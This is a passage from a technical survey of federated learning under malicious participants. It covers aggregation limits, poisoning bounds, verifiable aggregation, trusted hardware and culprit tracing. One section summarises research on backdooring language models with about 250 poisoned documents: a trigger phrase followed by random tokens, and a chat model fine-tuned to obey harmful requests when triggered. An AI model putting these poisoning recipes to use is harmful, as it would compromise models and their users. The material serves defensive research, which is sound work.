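Suppose the server averages m updates with equal weights, and none is longer than c. The largest change a malicious owner can make is to replace an update of length c with one of the same length in the opposite direction. This moves the sum by 2c, so t malicious owners can shift the mean by at most

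2tc / m.

The formula has no threshold at one half. One more malicious owner than expected adds 2c/m to the possible shift, but with Krum it could invalidate the guarantee.

In RoFL's experiments with handwritten digits, the server selected 30 owners per round. Without a limit, one malicious owner planted a backdoor in a single round by making its update 30 times as large. A limit of c = 4 prevented this. By the formula, the owner could then shift the mean by at most 0.27. With c = 1, the limit stopped the backdoor even when the malicious owner took part in every round, and ordinary accuracy hardly fell.

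However, even a small shift per round can be harmful. If the malicious owners push in the same direction for 500 rounds, the shifts can add up to as much as 1,000tc/m. The limit also has to be close to the length of honest updates. If honest updates all point the same way but are only a quarter as long as the limit, malicious owners who make up 20% of the total can cancel them completely and stop training, since each can offset four honest owners. Mozaffari and colleagues found that a fixed limit has this weakness late in training.

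Rare inputs are another weakness. Lycklama and colleagues distinguish attacks on common inputs, such as an ordinary 7, from attacks on unusual ones, such as a European 7 with a bar through it. Honest owners have many ordinary 7s, so their updates counteract attacks on those inputs, but they have few barred 7s. A good model also has to learn from rare examples, even when only one or two owners supply them. A size limit does little against attacks on rare inputs, because the malicious update doesn't need to be large.

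Lycklama and colleagues therefore don't abandon the owner bound. Their analysis assumes that fewer than 5% of the owners in a round are malicious.

### Two recent claims about malicious majorities

Some recent systems seem to need no honest majority, but this does not mean that the model will be accurate when most owners are malicious. PRoVEFL's threat model allows any subset of the owners to be malicious and requires one honest server. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) requires only two honest owners.

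PRoVEFL runs existing aggregation rules on encrypted updates. Several servers each hold part of the decryption key, and all of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. For Krum, they compute the distances between the encrypted updates, multiply them by a secret random number and decrypt the results. The multiplication hides the true distances but preserves their order, so the servers can still find the update with the lowest score. They check one another's work against commitments that the owners publish. If a check fails, an honest server can prevent a wrong result by withholding its part of the key, although it can't produce a correct result alone.

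The model's accuracy still depends on the rule. For Krum and the trimmed mean, Kasyap and colleagues require that fewer than half of the owners be malicious, and they tested up to 40%. In those tests, accuracy stayed close to the roughly 90% reached without an attack.

Even the privacy claim is doubtful, because the published commitments have the form g^u, without the random factor that RoFL's commitments use to hide the value. If an entry u of the update has 24 bits, it has about 17 million possible values, and anyone could try them all. The security argument assumes that nobody can work out u from g^u, which is reasonable only when u is too unpredictable to guess.

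VFEFL uses a single server and functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key learn one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Each owner holds a share of this key and proves that its encrypted model and key share are correctly formed, so a malicious owner can't sabotage the decryption. The scheme requires two honest owners for privacy, because if there were only one, the others could subtract their own models from the total to recover the honest owner's model, as in the earlier masking example. The server judges the updates using its own clean dataset, and Cai and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol.

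| Guarantee | PRoVEFL | VFEFL |
|---|---|---|
| Updates stay private | any number of malicious owners, at least one honest server | at least two honest owners, a semi-honest server |
| Aggregation is correct | at least one honest server, but any server can block the result | a semi-honest server |
| The model is accurate | depends on the rule, e.g. fewer than half malicious for Krum | clean data on the server |

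### Two ways past one half

The one-half limit doesn't apply to a server that has clean data of its own. FLTrust, a rule that PRoVEFL also supports, uses a small trusted dataset in every round:

1. The server trains the current model on its own data and obtains a trusted update u₀.
2. It gives each owner's update u_i the weight max(0, cos(u_i, u₀)). The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions.
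3. It rescales every update to the length of u₀ and takes the weighted average.

Suppose the trusted update is (1, 0), two honest owners send (0.8, 0.6), and three malicious owners send (−10, 0). The malicious updates have a cosine of −1 with the trusted update and get no weight, so the result is (0.8, 0.6) despite the malicious majority. But if the malicious owners send (0.8, −0.6) instead, all five updates get the same weight and the result is (0.8, −0.12), whose second entry has the wrong sign. The server cannot tell the two groups apart because the trusted update's second entry is zero.

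The trusted data therefore limits how well the method works. A few hundred clean pictures may be enough to estimate roughly how to improve overall accuracy, but they won't expose a backdoor unless they include its trigger. The attack described earlier that uses consistent random directions also defeated a defence with a small clean dataset.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, proposed list-decodable learning as another way to handle cases where half or more of the owners are malicious. The algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. Suppose three of ten owners are honest and report values near 5, while three malicious owners report 20 and four report 90. No rule can identify the honest group, but it is known to have at least three members. Ten owners can form at most three separate groups of that size,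 so the list 5, 20 and 90 must include a value close to the truth. In general, if a fraction α of the owners is honest, there can be at most 1/α such groups. The actual algorithms also have to handle honest values that are spread out and malicious values that overlap with them.

Someone still has to choose from the list. The same paper considers using a small set of trusted data to choose, which can be much smaller than a training set because it only has to separate a few candidates. But in federated learning, the server would have to choose in every round, since the owners need one model to continue from. Trusted data also can't separate a clean candidate from one with a backdoor if the two behave identically on the trusted examples.

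List-decodable learning replaces the honest-majority assumption with a weaker one, that at least a known fraction of owners are honest. If the server assumes that at least 30% are honest but only 20% are, its list of candidate answers may not include the correct one.

### Proofs and hardware for the server

Checks can also replace some of the trust in the server. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, have the server prove that it followed the agreed aggregation rule, including the decision about which owners to exclude. Their system is for cross-silo groups and works as follows:

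1. Each owner scales its update to a standard length and publishes commitments to the entries and the original length on a public board that nobody can edit afterwards. It sends the values themselves to the server.
2. The server computes the sum of the scaled updates and excludes those whose cosine with it is below a threshold.
3. It averages the remaining updates at their original lengths.
4. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs of the cosines, the exclusions and the average. Anyone can check these against the board without learning who was excluded.

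The server can't quietly leave an owner out, because the proof has to cover every valid submission on the board.

The need for proofs restricts the choice of rule. Proving a sort takes a lot of computation, which rules out the median in practice, so the system uses only simple algebra and comparisons. This restriction reduced accuracy only slightly in tests with 20 or 30 owners. Over three datasets and six attacks, the average loss was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. An earlier version of the method that is impractical to prove lost 1.8 points. The proofs took minutes and hundreds of megabytes in these tests. None of the six attacks was a backdoor with a trigger.

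Lesaignoux and colleagues still assume that at most half of the owners are malicious, since otherwise the malicious updates could determine the direction with which the server compares every owner's update. The server can also read all the updates, so a malicious server can violate the owners' privacy, although it can't falsify the result undetected.

Trusted hardware can hide the updates from the server's operator. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the operator can't read. It signs a statement identifying the program it is running, and the owners check this statement before sending anything.

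*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) shows why this isn't enough for a method that adds related random noise in successive rounds to protect privacy. The hardware loses its memory in a crash, so it has to save its state in encrypted form. A malicious operator can restore an old state and run the same round twice, first with a target and several fake owners, then with only the fake owners. If the noise is the same both times, subtracting the results reveals the target's update.

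In their system, a random group of owners therefore checks in each round that the hardware is using the latest state. If 10% of owners are corrupt and a forgery succeeds only when every auditor is corrupt, eight auditors reduce the chance of a successful forgery to 1 in 100 million. If half of the owners are corrupt, it takes 27 auditors to reach about the same chance. A real system needs more, because some auditors drop out.

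The guarantee thus holds only if the corrupt fraction of all owners stays within a set limit. Takagi and Hasegawa rely on a trusted authority to certify a list of owners that meets this limit. Their proof also assumes that the hardware does not leak secrets, so it excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from information such as timing or memory access. The system protects privacy but not accuracy, since corrupt owners in the formal model can submit anything.

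### Finding the culprit afterwards

Some attacks will pass every check during training. *UTrace* describes a way to find the owners responsible once someone notices a wrong prediction. The method is designed for the outsourced setting and could complement a defence such as SafeNet.

The method compares the direction in which each training example pushes the model's parameters (its gradient) with the direction in which the misclassified example would push them if the model were trained to give the wrong answer. Poisoned examples have to push in a similar direction, or they would not have caused the error.

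1. During training, the servers save versions of the model at regular intervals, with a compressed gradient for every training example. The gradients cover only the last layer or two, which saves time and storage.
2. After a suspicious prediction, they compute its gradient for each saved version.
3. They score each training example by the cosine between its gradient and that of the suspicious prediction, added up over the saved versions.
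4. An owner's score is the average of its k highest-scoring examples, where k = 32 worked well for photographs. The servers rank the owners and may accuse those above a threshold.

Averaging only the highest scores matters when an owner has poisoned very little of its data. Suppose five of an owner's 5,000 pictures are poisoned and score 0.9, and the rest score zero. The average over all pictures is 0.0009, but the average over the top 32 is 0.14. The servers do the calculation on shares and reveal only the owners' scores, since scores for single examples could expose private data.

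An earlier method, Camel, approximately removes one owner's data from the model and checks whether the error disappears. Unlike gradient scores, this method fails if two owners contribute the same poison, because removing either owner's data leaves the other's in place.

The experiments divided photographs among ten owners with similar data. The table shows the share of malicious owners that each method identified. The thresholds were chosen so that ordinary errors would lead to accusations against only 0.1% of owners.

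| Attack | UTrace, 1 malicious owner | UTrace, 4 malicious owners | Removal method, 1 malicious owner | Removal method, 4 malicious owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with wrong labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong labels for one group of similar pictures | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| Targeted attack with correct labels | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Backdoor with correct labels | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9% |

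For the backdoor with wrong labels, the removal method also flagged up to 2.5% of innocent owners as malicious, compared with at most 0.02% for UTrace. Attackers could also mislead it easily. In one attack, the trigger made the model misclassify each class as a different one, and the attacker gave many of the poisoned examples random labels. The removal method then identified fewer than 2% of the malicious owners, while UTrace identified about 90% or more.

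The main weakness is attacks in which the attacker changes the pictures slightly but keeps the correct labels, so the poisoned examples look much like honest ones. UTrace still ranked a malicious owner first in every test of the targeted attack, which could help an investigator, but the scores were seldom high enough to support an accusation.

Preparing for a trace with protection against malicious servers took 1,372 hours for the photographs, about half as long as for Camel. Each trace then took about three minutes on a local network but more than six hours on a simulated long-distance connection.

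UTrace also keeps an honest-majority assumption. The adversary may control only a minority of the data owners, a minority of the servers, and a minority of the organisations that run the model. The person who reports the error must also be honest, since a false report could incriminate an innocent owner. UTrace might also miss an attack if the model learns it between two saved versions, or if the poisoned examples cause the error only indirectly, by changing the model's earlier layers.

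## What the bound counts: owners, samples or participants in a round

"10% malicious" can describe very different adversaries. Suppose 1,000 owners hold 100 records each and the server selects 30 owners per round.

| What the 10% refers to | What the adversary controls |
|---|---|
| Owners | everything that 100 owners contribute |
| Records in the pooled data | any 10,000 of the 100,000 records, possibly a few from every owner |
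| Participants in a round | 3 of the 30 selected owners, in every round |

The views disagree partly because their bounds count different things. The one-half limit applies to the updates that the server combines in one round, while SafeNet's limit applies to owners who each contribute once. The ceilings of 0.1% and 0.01% apply to all the owners of a service, most of whom take no part in a given round.

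### Owners and records

Suppose ten organisations have 18,000 records between them. One holds 9,000 and the others hold 1,000 each. If one organisation is malicious, the malicious fraction of owners is 10%, but the malicious fraction of records is 50% if it is the large organisation and about 6% if it is one of the others. Federated averaging weights owners by their number of records, so the large organisation would have half the total weight.

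Giving all ten organisations equal weight would reduce the influence of the one with 9,000 records to a tenth of the total, but would waste data if that organisation is honest. If all records come from the same distribution with variance σ², the average of the ten organisations' averages has variance (σ²/9,000 + 9σ²/1,000)/100, or about σ²/11,000. The estimate would be about as precise as one from 11,000 records, instead of 18,000.

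A 10% limit on malicious records allows 1,800 of them. The adversary could take over one small organisation but not two, or change a fifth of the large organisation's records. It could also change a tenth of every organisation's records, leaving none with clean data.

### Why it helps to know who supplied the data

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) compares an adversary who corrupts a fraction of the samples in one dataset with an adversary who corrupts the same fraction of the datasets in a collection. Suppose ten hospitals hold 1,000 records each, and 5% of the records concern patients with a rare disease. A drug is safe for these patients, and a model has to learn this from the records.

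If the adversary may change any 10% of the records, it can reverse the answer in half of the 500 records on the rare disease, so that every hospital has as many records with the answer "no" as "yes". The data would look the same if the true answer were "no", so an algorithm can only guess, and a wrong guess makes the model wrong in 5% of all cases. More data doesn't help, because the number of records the adversary may change grows in proportion. If the disease made up 20% of the records, the adversary could use its full 10% on them, and a wrong guess would make the model wrong in 20% of all cases. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a general proof from 2002 that an adversary who controls a fraction α of a single dataset can prevent any algorithm from reliably getting its error below 2α.

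If the adversary instead controls one hospital, the other nine each have about 50 records on the disease, all labeled "yes". The malicious hospital can submit 450 records labeled "no". A server that merges all the data then has 450 records with each label and again has to guess. If the server keeps the datasets separate, it can detect that nine hospitals agree and one doesn't.

Konstantinov and colleagues prove that this difference is general. For any method that merges the data first, there is a learning problem with a perfect solution on which 10% of owners can push the error above 1.4% with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however much data there is. Their own method keeps the datasets separate until it has filtered them:

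1. For each pair of owners, the server finds the largest difference in error that any candidate model shows between the two datasets.
2. It trusts an owner if this difference is below a threshold for at least half of the other owners.
3. It trains a model on the merged data of the trusted owners.

If most owners are honest, a trusted owner's data must resemble those of at least one honest owner, so the trusted owner's data can't do much harm. In the example, a model that always answers "yes" for the rare disease makes no errors on the honest hospitals' records of that disease but is wrong on 45% of the malicious hospital's data, so the server excludes that hospital. As datasets grow, honest owners' data become more alike and the threshold can shrink towards zero.

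With s records per owner, the model's error exceeds the best possible one by roughly

1/√((m − t)s) + (t/m)/√s,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Both terms approach zero as s grows, so the model can come as close to the best possible error as the owners like. Yin and colleagues found nearly the same rate for the trimmed mean, but this result covers more kinds of model and the method doesn't need to know t. For ten owners with 10,000 records each, one of them malicious, the formula gives 0.0043. An honest owner who trained alone would get 0.01, so cooperation can pay even with a malicious partner.

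The result is about data and doesn't provide a practical algorithm, because the first step searches over all candidate models, which is infeasible for neural networks. Each owner also needs a large dataset, because adding more owners can't bring the guaranteed error below (t/m)/(8s). The result is therefore more relevant to hospitals than to phones with a few dozen examples each.

The theorem also assumes that all datasets have the same size and come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover the group with one large organisation. Splitting that organisation's 9,000 records into nine datasets would make the sizes equal, but if the organisation were malicious, nine of the 18 datasets would be too, and the guarantee requires fewer than half.

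An adversary's strength also depends on when it chooses which datasets to corrupt. One that inspects all the datasets first is stronger than one that has to choose in advance, because it can remove the most useful ones. The proof for this stronger adversary replaces t/m in the second term with its fourth root, so 0.1 becomes 0.56 when 10% of owners are malicious. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that a better proof would remove this gap.

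Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, combine the two ways of counting. They let t of the m owners have completely poisoned data and b of the s records of every other owner be poisoned as well. The best achievable error is then proportional to

(t/m)·ζ² + (b/s)·σ²,

where ζ² measures how much gradients differ between honest owners and σ² how much they differ between one owner's records. If all owners draw from the same distribution, ζ is zero and wholly malicious owners do no lasting damage, which agrees with Konstantinov and colleagues. If ζ² is four times σ², poisoning 10% of owners does four times as much damage as poisoning 10% of everyone's records, although the number of false records is the same.

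### Limiting how far an owner can depart from honest data

An adversary may also control only part of what an owner submits, for example by tampering with one of a hospital's scanners. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) describes such cases with two numbers, k and p. The adversary picks k of the m owners before training starts (k has the same role as t). Whenever one of them contributes an example, the adversary may draw it from a false distribution whose total variation distance from the honest one is at most p. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. With p = 0.2, the adversary could leave 80% of an owner's examples honest and choose the rest freely. With p = 1, it fully controls the k owners.

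Let μ be the probability that training without an attack produces a model with some bad property, such as misdiagnosing a particular patient. The theorem states that for any training method there is an attack that raises this probability to about

μ^(1 − p·k/m).

| Adversary | μ = 0.01% | μ = 1% | μ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of owners, p = 0.2 | 0.012% | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| 10% of owners, p = 1 | 0.025% | 1.6% | 12.6% |
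| 50% of owners, p = 1 | 1% | 10% | 31.6% |

In this attack, the adversary draws an example from the owner's honest distribution and simulates the rest of training. It submits the example if the simulated model has the bad property and draws again otherwise. An honest owner could have submitted any of these examples, so checks on individual records can't expose the attack. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent it either, because the adversary only needs to see the joint model. However, the adversary must be able to sample from the honest owners' distributions. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this assumption by analogy with security definitions in cryptography, which give the adversary any information that might leak.

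No defence can keep the damage below these figures, and specific attacks can do far more. The attack amplifies an existing risk, so it achieves nothing if μ is zero. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger would almost never arise from honest data, so the theorem is of little use for backdoors. The theorem is compatible with the result of Konstantinov and colleagues because the chance that their method produces a bad model approaches zero as the datasets grow.

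The first version of this work, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), stated a stronger result, by which full control of 10% of owners could raise a 1% risk to about 11%. This can't be right in general, because the same formula would raise a risk of zero to 10%, even though the attack uses only examples that honest owners could have submitted.

### From the whole population to one round

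In cross-device learning, the server's aggregation rule sees only the owners selected for the round. Suppose 10% of a large service's owners are malicious and the server selects 30 at random. On average three of the 30 are malicious, but the chance of exactly j is

C(30, j) · 0.1^j · 0.9^(30 − j),

where C(30, j) is the number of ways to choose j owners out of 30. An operator might set the rule to tolerate nine, which is three times the average. Adding up the formula for j = 10 to 30 gives a 0.045% chance that a round exceeds this limit. The chance that none of 1,000 rounds does is (1 − 0.00045)^1000, or about 63%, so the limit fails at least once with a probability of about 37%. To keep this probability below 1%, the rule would have to tolerate 12 of the 30. That is 40% of the round, or four times the malicious fraction of the population.

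The malicious share varies more in small rounds. If 10% of all owners are malicious and each round has ten owners, at least half are malicious in 0.16% of rounds, and the chance that this happens within 1,000 rounds is about 81%. With 30 owners per round, it happens in 1 of 28 million rounds. The total number of owners also matters when it is small. If there are exactly 100 owners, ten of them malicious, the chance that a round of 30 includes all ten is about 1 in 576,000.

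In *FedVal*, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) make a similar calculation for a rule that tolerates up to 40% malicious owners in a round. They conclude that if 10% of all owners are malicious and 30 owners are selected per round, the rule would very probably fail within 25,000 rounds. But their formula counts a round as a failure when nine or more of the 30 selected owners (30%) are malicious. Exceeding 40% takes at least 13, and the chance of that happening within 25,000 rounds is about 6%.

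Their broader point is still correct, since the rule has to tolerate a larger malicious fraction than the population contains. But this safety margin can hurt performance. In one of their tests with 10% malicious owners, Multi-Krum discarded half of the updates and did worse than plain averaging. The attack had made its updates hard to recognise, so Multi-Krum discarded many honest ones, and the malicious share of those it kept rose.

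In a round of 30 owners, the 5% limit of Lycklama and colleagues allows at most one malicious owner. Even if only 0.1% of the population is malicious, which is Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling for data poisoning, there is about a 35% chance that at least one of 1,000 such rounds exceeds this limit by including two or more malicious owners.

### How many owners an attacker needs

Chen and colleagues use a sampling argument to show that an attack needs an unrealistic number of malicious owners. In their example, the server selects 10 of 100 owners per round, and an attack requires at least four malicious owners in the round. They calculate that at least 71 of the 100 owners must be malicious for a round to include at least four of them with 99% probability.

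The figure of 71 is correct if the server could select the same owner twice in a round. With 70% malicious owners, the chance of at least four among ten independent draws is 98.9%, and with 71% it is 99.1%. But a server selects ten different owners. With M malicious owners among the 100, the chance of exactly j in the round is then

C(M, j) · C(100 − M, 10 − j) / C(100, 10).

Adding up j = 4 to 10 gives 98.9% for M = 68 and 99.1% for M = 69, so 69 are enough.

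The small correction matters less than the assumption that the attack has to work in almost every round. If only ten of the 100 owners are malicious, at least four are selected in 0.82% of rounds, and the chance of at least one such round reaches 99% after 558 rounds. An attacker who can wait for one such round therefore needs about a seventh as many malicious owners as one who needs nearly every round to succeed.

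The harm one bad round can do depends on the rule and the attack. With the trimmed mean or Krum, a round with more malicious participants than the rule tolerates can produce an arbitrarily bad model. If the attack was meant to lower accuracy, the operator can notice the drop and go back to an older version, or later rounds may repair the damage. A backdoor gives the operator no such warning, and in RoFL's test without a size limit, it took only one round to plant. A bad round matters much less when updates have a size limit, because that defense has no threshold number of malicious participants to exceed.

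Privacy failures are different because nobody can undo them. In Takagi and Hasegawa's system, one round in which all the auditors are corrupt could be enough to expose an owner's update.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

All the limits so far are fractions. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that for some backdoors the number of poisoned examples matters and the fraction hardly does. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got more text, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

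Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as success. The increase exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

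The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the backdoor. Further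 training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

These models were trained on one pooled dataset, with no separate owners and no aggregation rule. The finding applies most directly to ordinary MPC training, which also pools the owners' data. One owner among thousands could easily supply 250 documents, so a low malicious fraction would not rule out a backdoor in MPC training.

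In federated averaging, the server averages each update with those of the other selected owners, and a phone may take part only once, so a few hundred poisoned examples on one phone would probably have much less effect than in pooled training. The study doesn't show how many phones an attacker would need. In SafeNet, all 250 documents would affect only one vote if they came from one owner. The study's result also doesn't extend to attacks on overall accuracy, which clean data counteract directly.

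A percentage seems to be the wrong way to limit backdoors in pooled data. If the clean data grow tenfold and the limit stays at 0.1%, the number of poisoned examples allowed also grows tenfold, while the number the attacker needs stays about the same.

### When poisoned data are as strong as arbitrary updates

A bound on malicious owners also depends on what each of them can do. For example, data poisoning was weaker than model poisoning for the earlier function that returns the larger of two numbers.

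For some other models, poisoned data can produce any update. Suppose a model predicts wx, its error is (wx − y)², where y is the label, and w is currently 0. For an example with x = 1, the gradient is 2(w − y), which equals −2y. An adversary who wants to send a gradient of −1,000 can label this example 500.

In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove that an adversary in personalised federated learning can turn any attack with arbitrary gradients into one with poisoned data. In this setting, owners train together but each gets its own model. According to *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), the adversary chooses a target model, generates random inputs and labels them with that model. Training on these examples then gives approximately the target model. Attacks built this way succeeded against linear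 regression and classification.

The proof requires the learning system to be probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with enough data it is very likely to come close to the right model. This property helps when owners are honest, but it also means that enough invented data will produce the adversary's model. The adversary must therefore be able to invent as many examples as it needs, which a cap on each owner's data can prevent.

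Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) ask whether defending against arbitrary updates is excessive if owners can only poison data. They prove that t owners with poisoned data can force an error proportional to (t/m)·ζ² on any standard gradient-based algorithm. A version of the trimmed mean, in which owners send running averages of their gradients, keeps the error at that level even if the malicious owners send arbitrary updates, so the stronger defence doesn't worsen the best guarantee.

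This result assumes an honest majority and limits on how much honest gradients vary, both within and between owners. It also assumes that the model's error changes smoothly with its parameters and that the gradient is small only where the error is close to its minimum. Neural networks may not meet this last condition. The proof concerns the hardest problems of this type, so data poisoning may be much weaker on a particular task.

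These results also affect Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceilings, which are ten times higher for data poisoning than for arbitrary updates because poisoning data requires less access to the phone. If a system meets the conditions of the 2022 proof and doesn't cap the data per owner, an adversary who can only poison data could achieve the same effect as one who sends arbitrary updates. The operator would therefore have to plan for arbitrary updates from up to 0.1% of owners.

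## How differences between honest owners lower the tolerable fraction

Suppose three hospitals, one of them malicious, train a model that sets an alarm threshold for a blood test. One honest hospital treats mostly young adults, for whom the best threshold is 10, and the other treats mostly elderly patients, for whom it is 20. The best compromise between them is 15. The malicious hospital reports 10, as if it also treated mostly young adults.

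The server receives 10, 20 and 10. If the second hospital were malicious and the other two honest, it would receive the same reports, but the right answer would be 10. Any answer the server chooses is off by at least 2.5 in one of the two cases. The median is 10, which leaves out the elderly patients.

More patients wouldn't reduce the error, because each honest hospital already knows its own best threshold. The error depends on how much those thresholds differ. If they were 10 and 10.2, the unavoidable error would be only 0.05.

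### Gradient dissimilarity

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe such differences with two constants, G and B. Let L_i(θ) be owner i's average error for a model with parameters θ, and let L_H(θ) be the average of L_i(θ) over the honest owners. The owners satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every θ,

average over honest owners of ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L_H(θ)‖².

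The left side measures how far honest gradients spread around their average. That average is zero at the best model for the honest owners as a group, so G limits the spread there. B limits how fast the spread grows as the model moves away from that point.

In the threshold example, let each hospital's error be ½(θ − a)², where a is its own best threshold. The honest hospitals' gradients are θ − 10 and θ − 20. Each always differs from their average by 5, so G = 5 and B = 0.

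B is above zero when some owners have more information about a parameter than others. Suppose the model also estimates how much a drug raises the test result, and only the second hospital prescribes the drug. The first hospital's gradient for this parameter is always zero, while the second's is θ − a, where a is now the drug's true effect. The average gradient is half of θ − a, and each hospital's gradient differs from it by that same amount, so G = 0 and B = 1. Allouah and colleagues use a similar pair of owners to show that G alone can't bound the differences between gradients even in simple regression, because those differences grow without limit as θ moves away from a.

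### The error floor and the breakdown point

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that when B = 0, no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of (t/m) · G²/μ. Here μ is the curvature of the honest owners' average error in its flattest direction. The result holds however much data the owners have and however long they train. Allouah and colleagues extended it to other values of B. The error above the best possible is at least

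(1/8μ) · t · G² / (m − (2 + B²)t), provided that t/m < 1/(2 + B²).

For the threshold example (m = 3, t = 1, G = 5, B = 0 and μ = 1), this gives 25/8 = 3.125. An answer that is off by 2.5 has exactly this excess error, since ½ · 2.5² = 3.125.

If t/m reaches 1/(2 + B²), the malicious owners can make the error arbitrarily large. The breakdown point when honest owners differ is therefore 1/(2 + B²), which equals the usual one half only if B = 0.

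| B | Breakdown point | Largest t with 20 owners | Error floor with t = 3, relative to B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 3 | 7 |

The drug example shows why the limit falls. If the second hospital reports that the drug raises the result by 5 and the malicious one reports 500, the first hospital has no data to tell which report is correct. One malicious hospital out of three is enough to cause a tie, and one third is the limit for B = 1.

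The same reasoning gives the general formula. Suppose q honest owners have data on a parameter and the other m − t − q honest owners have none. B² is then the ratio of uninformed to informed honest owners, (m − t − q)/q. A tie occurs when there are as many malicious owners as informed ones. Setting q = t gives B² = (m − 2t)/t, so the malicious fraction is t/m = 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues' proof uses a similar construction, in which the uninformed owners have a very weak preference instead of none.

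A server can tolerate almost this fraction if its aggregation rule is good enough. Allouah and colleagues rate a rule by a number κ. The squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates must be at most κ times the average squared distance of those updates from their average. Training works if κB² < 1. The best possible κ is t/(m − 2t), which turns this condition into t/m < 1/(2 + B²). Known rules have a somewhat larger κ, so their guarantees hold only for smaller malicious fractions. Malicious owners may also slow training, because the guaranteed rate of progress contains the factor 1 − κB².

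B is hard to know in advance. For a broad class of convex problems, Allouah and colleagues prove that B² is at most 2L/μ − 1, where L is the sharpest curvature of any honest owner's error. If L is ten times μ, B² could be as high as 19, and the theory guarantees robustness only when the malicious fraction is below 1/21, or about 5%. The true B may be much smaller than this bound allows.

An experiment with handwritten digits also found a tolerable fraction well below one half. Ten honest owners each had images of a single digit, and between one and nine malicious owners reversed the direction of their updates. All four aggregation rules tested, including Krum and the trimmed mean, failed once more than a quarter of the owners were malicious. The division of the data was extreme, and a better rule might have tolerated a larger malicious fraction.

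### When exact recovery is possible

Honest owners can have very different data and still share the same best model. In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) proved that a server can find the honest owners' exact best model if and only if their objectives have enough redundancy. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) calls the formal condition 2f-redundancy, where f is the number of malicious owners, written t here. It requires every group of at least m − 2t honest owners to have the same best model as all the honest owners together.

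With ten owners, two of them malicious, any six honest owners must lead to the same model as all eight. The server cannot tell which eight owners are honest, and two possible groups of eight may have only six members in common. If the best model for those six is also the best for each group, it doesn't matter which group is honest.

For example, suppose each owner's data determine a line, and the model is a point. If the honest owners' lines all cross at one point, any two different lines among them are enough to find it, even if no two owners have the same data. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) notes that redundancy is easy to achieve in networks of sensors that observe the same thing, and in learning when all owners' data are alike.

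In the drug example, redundancy leads to the same limit as B. The honest owners with data on the drug must outnumber the malicious owners. If t or fewer honest owners have that data, a group of m − 2t honest owners may include none of them, in which case it can't determine the drug's effect.

Real data contain noise, so two groups will rarely have exactly the same best model. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes an approximate version of the condition, in which the groups' best models may be up to a distance ε from the true one.

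If even this fails, the server has to settle for a different goal. *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) studies algorithms that find the best model for some weighted combination of the honest owners' objectives. The weights need not be equal, so a model can meet this goal and still perform badly for some honest owners.

### Honest minorities

Robust rules can fail on uneven data even without an attacker. Suppose 51 owners report 1 and 50 report −1. The average is close to zero, but the median and Krum both give 1. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this problem with 20 honest owners and a dataset in which some digits were more common than others. In the uneven version of the test, each owner had only some of the digits.

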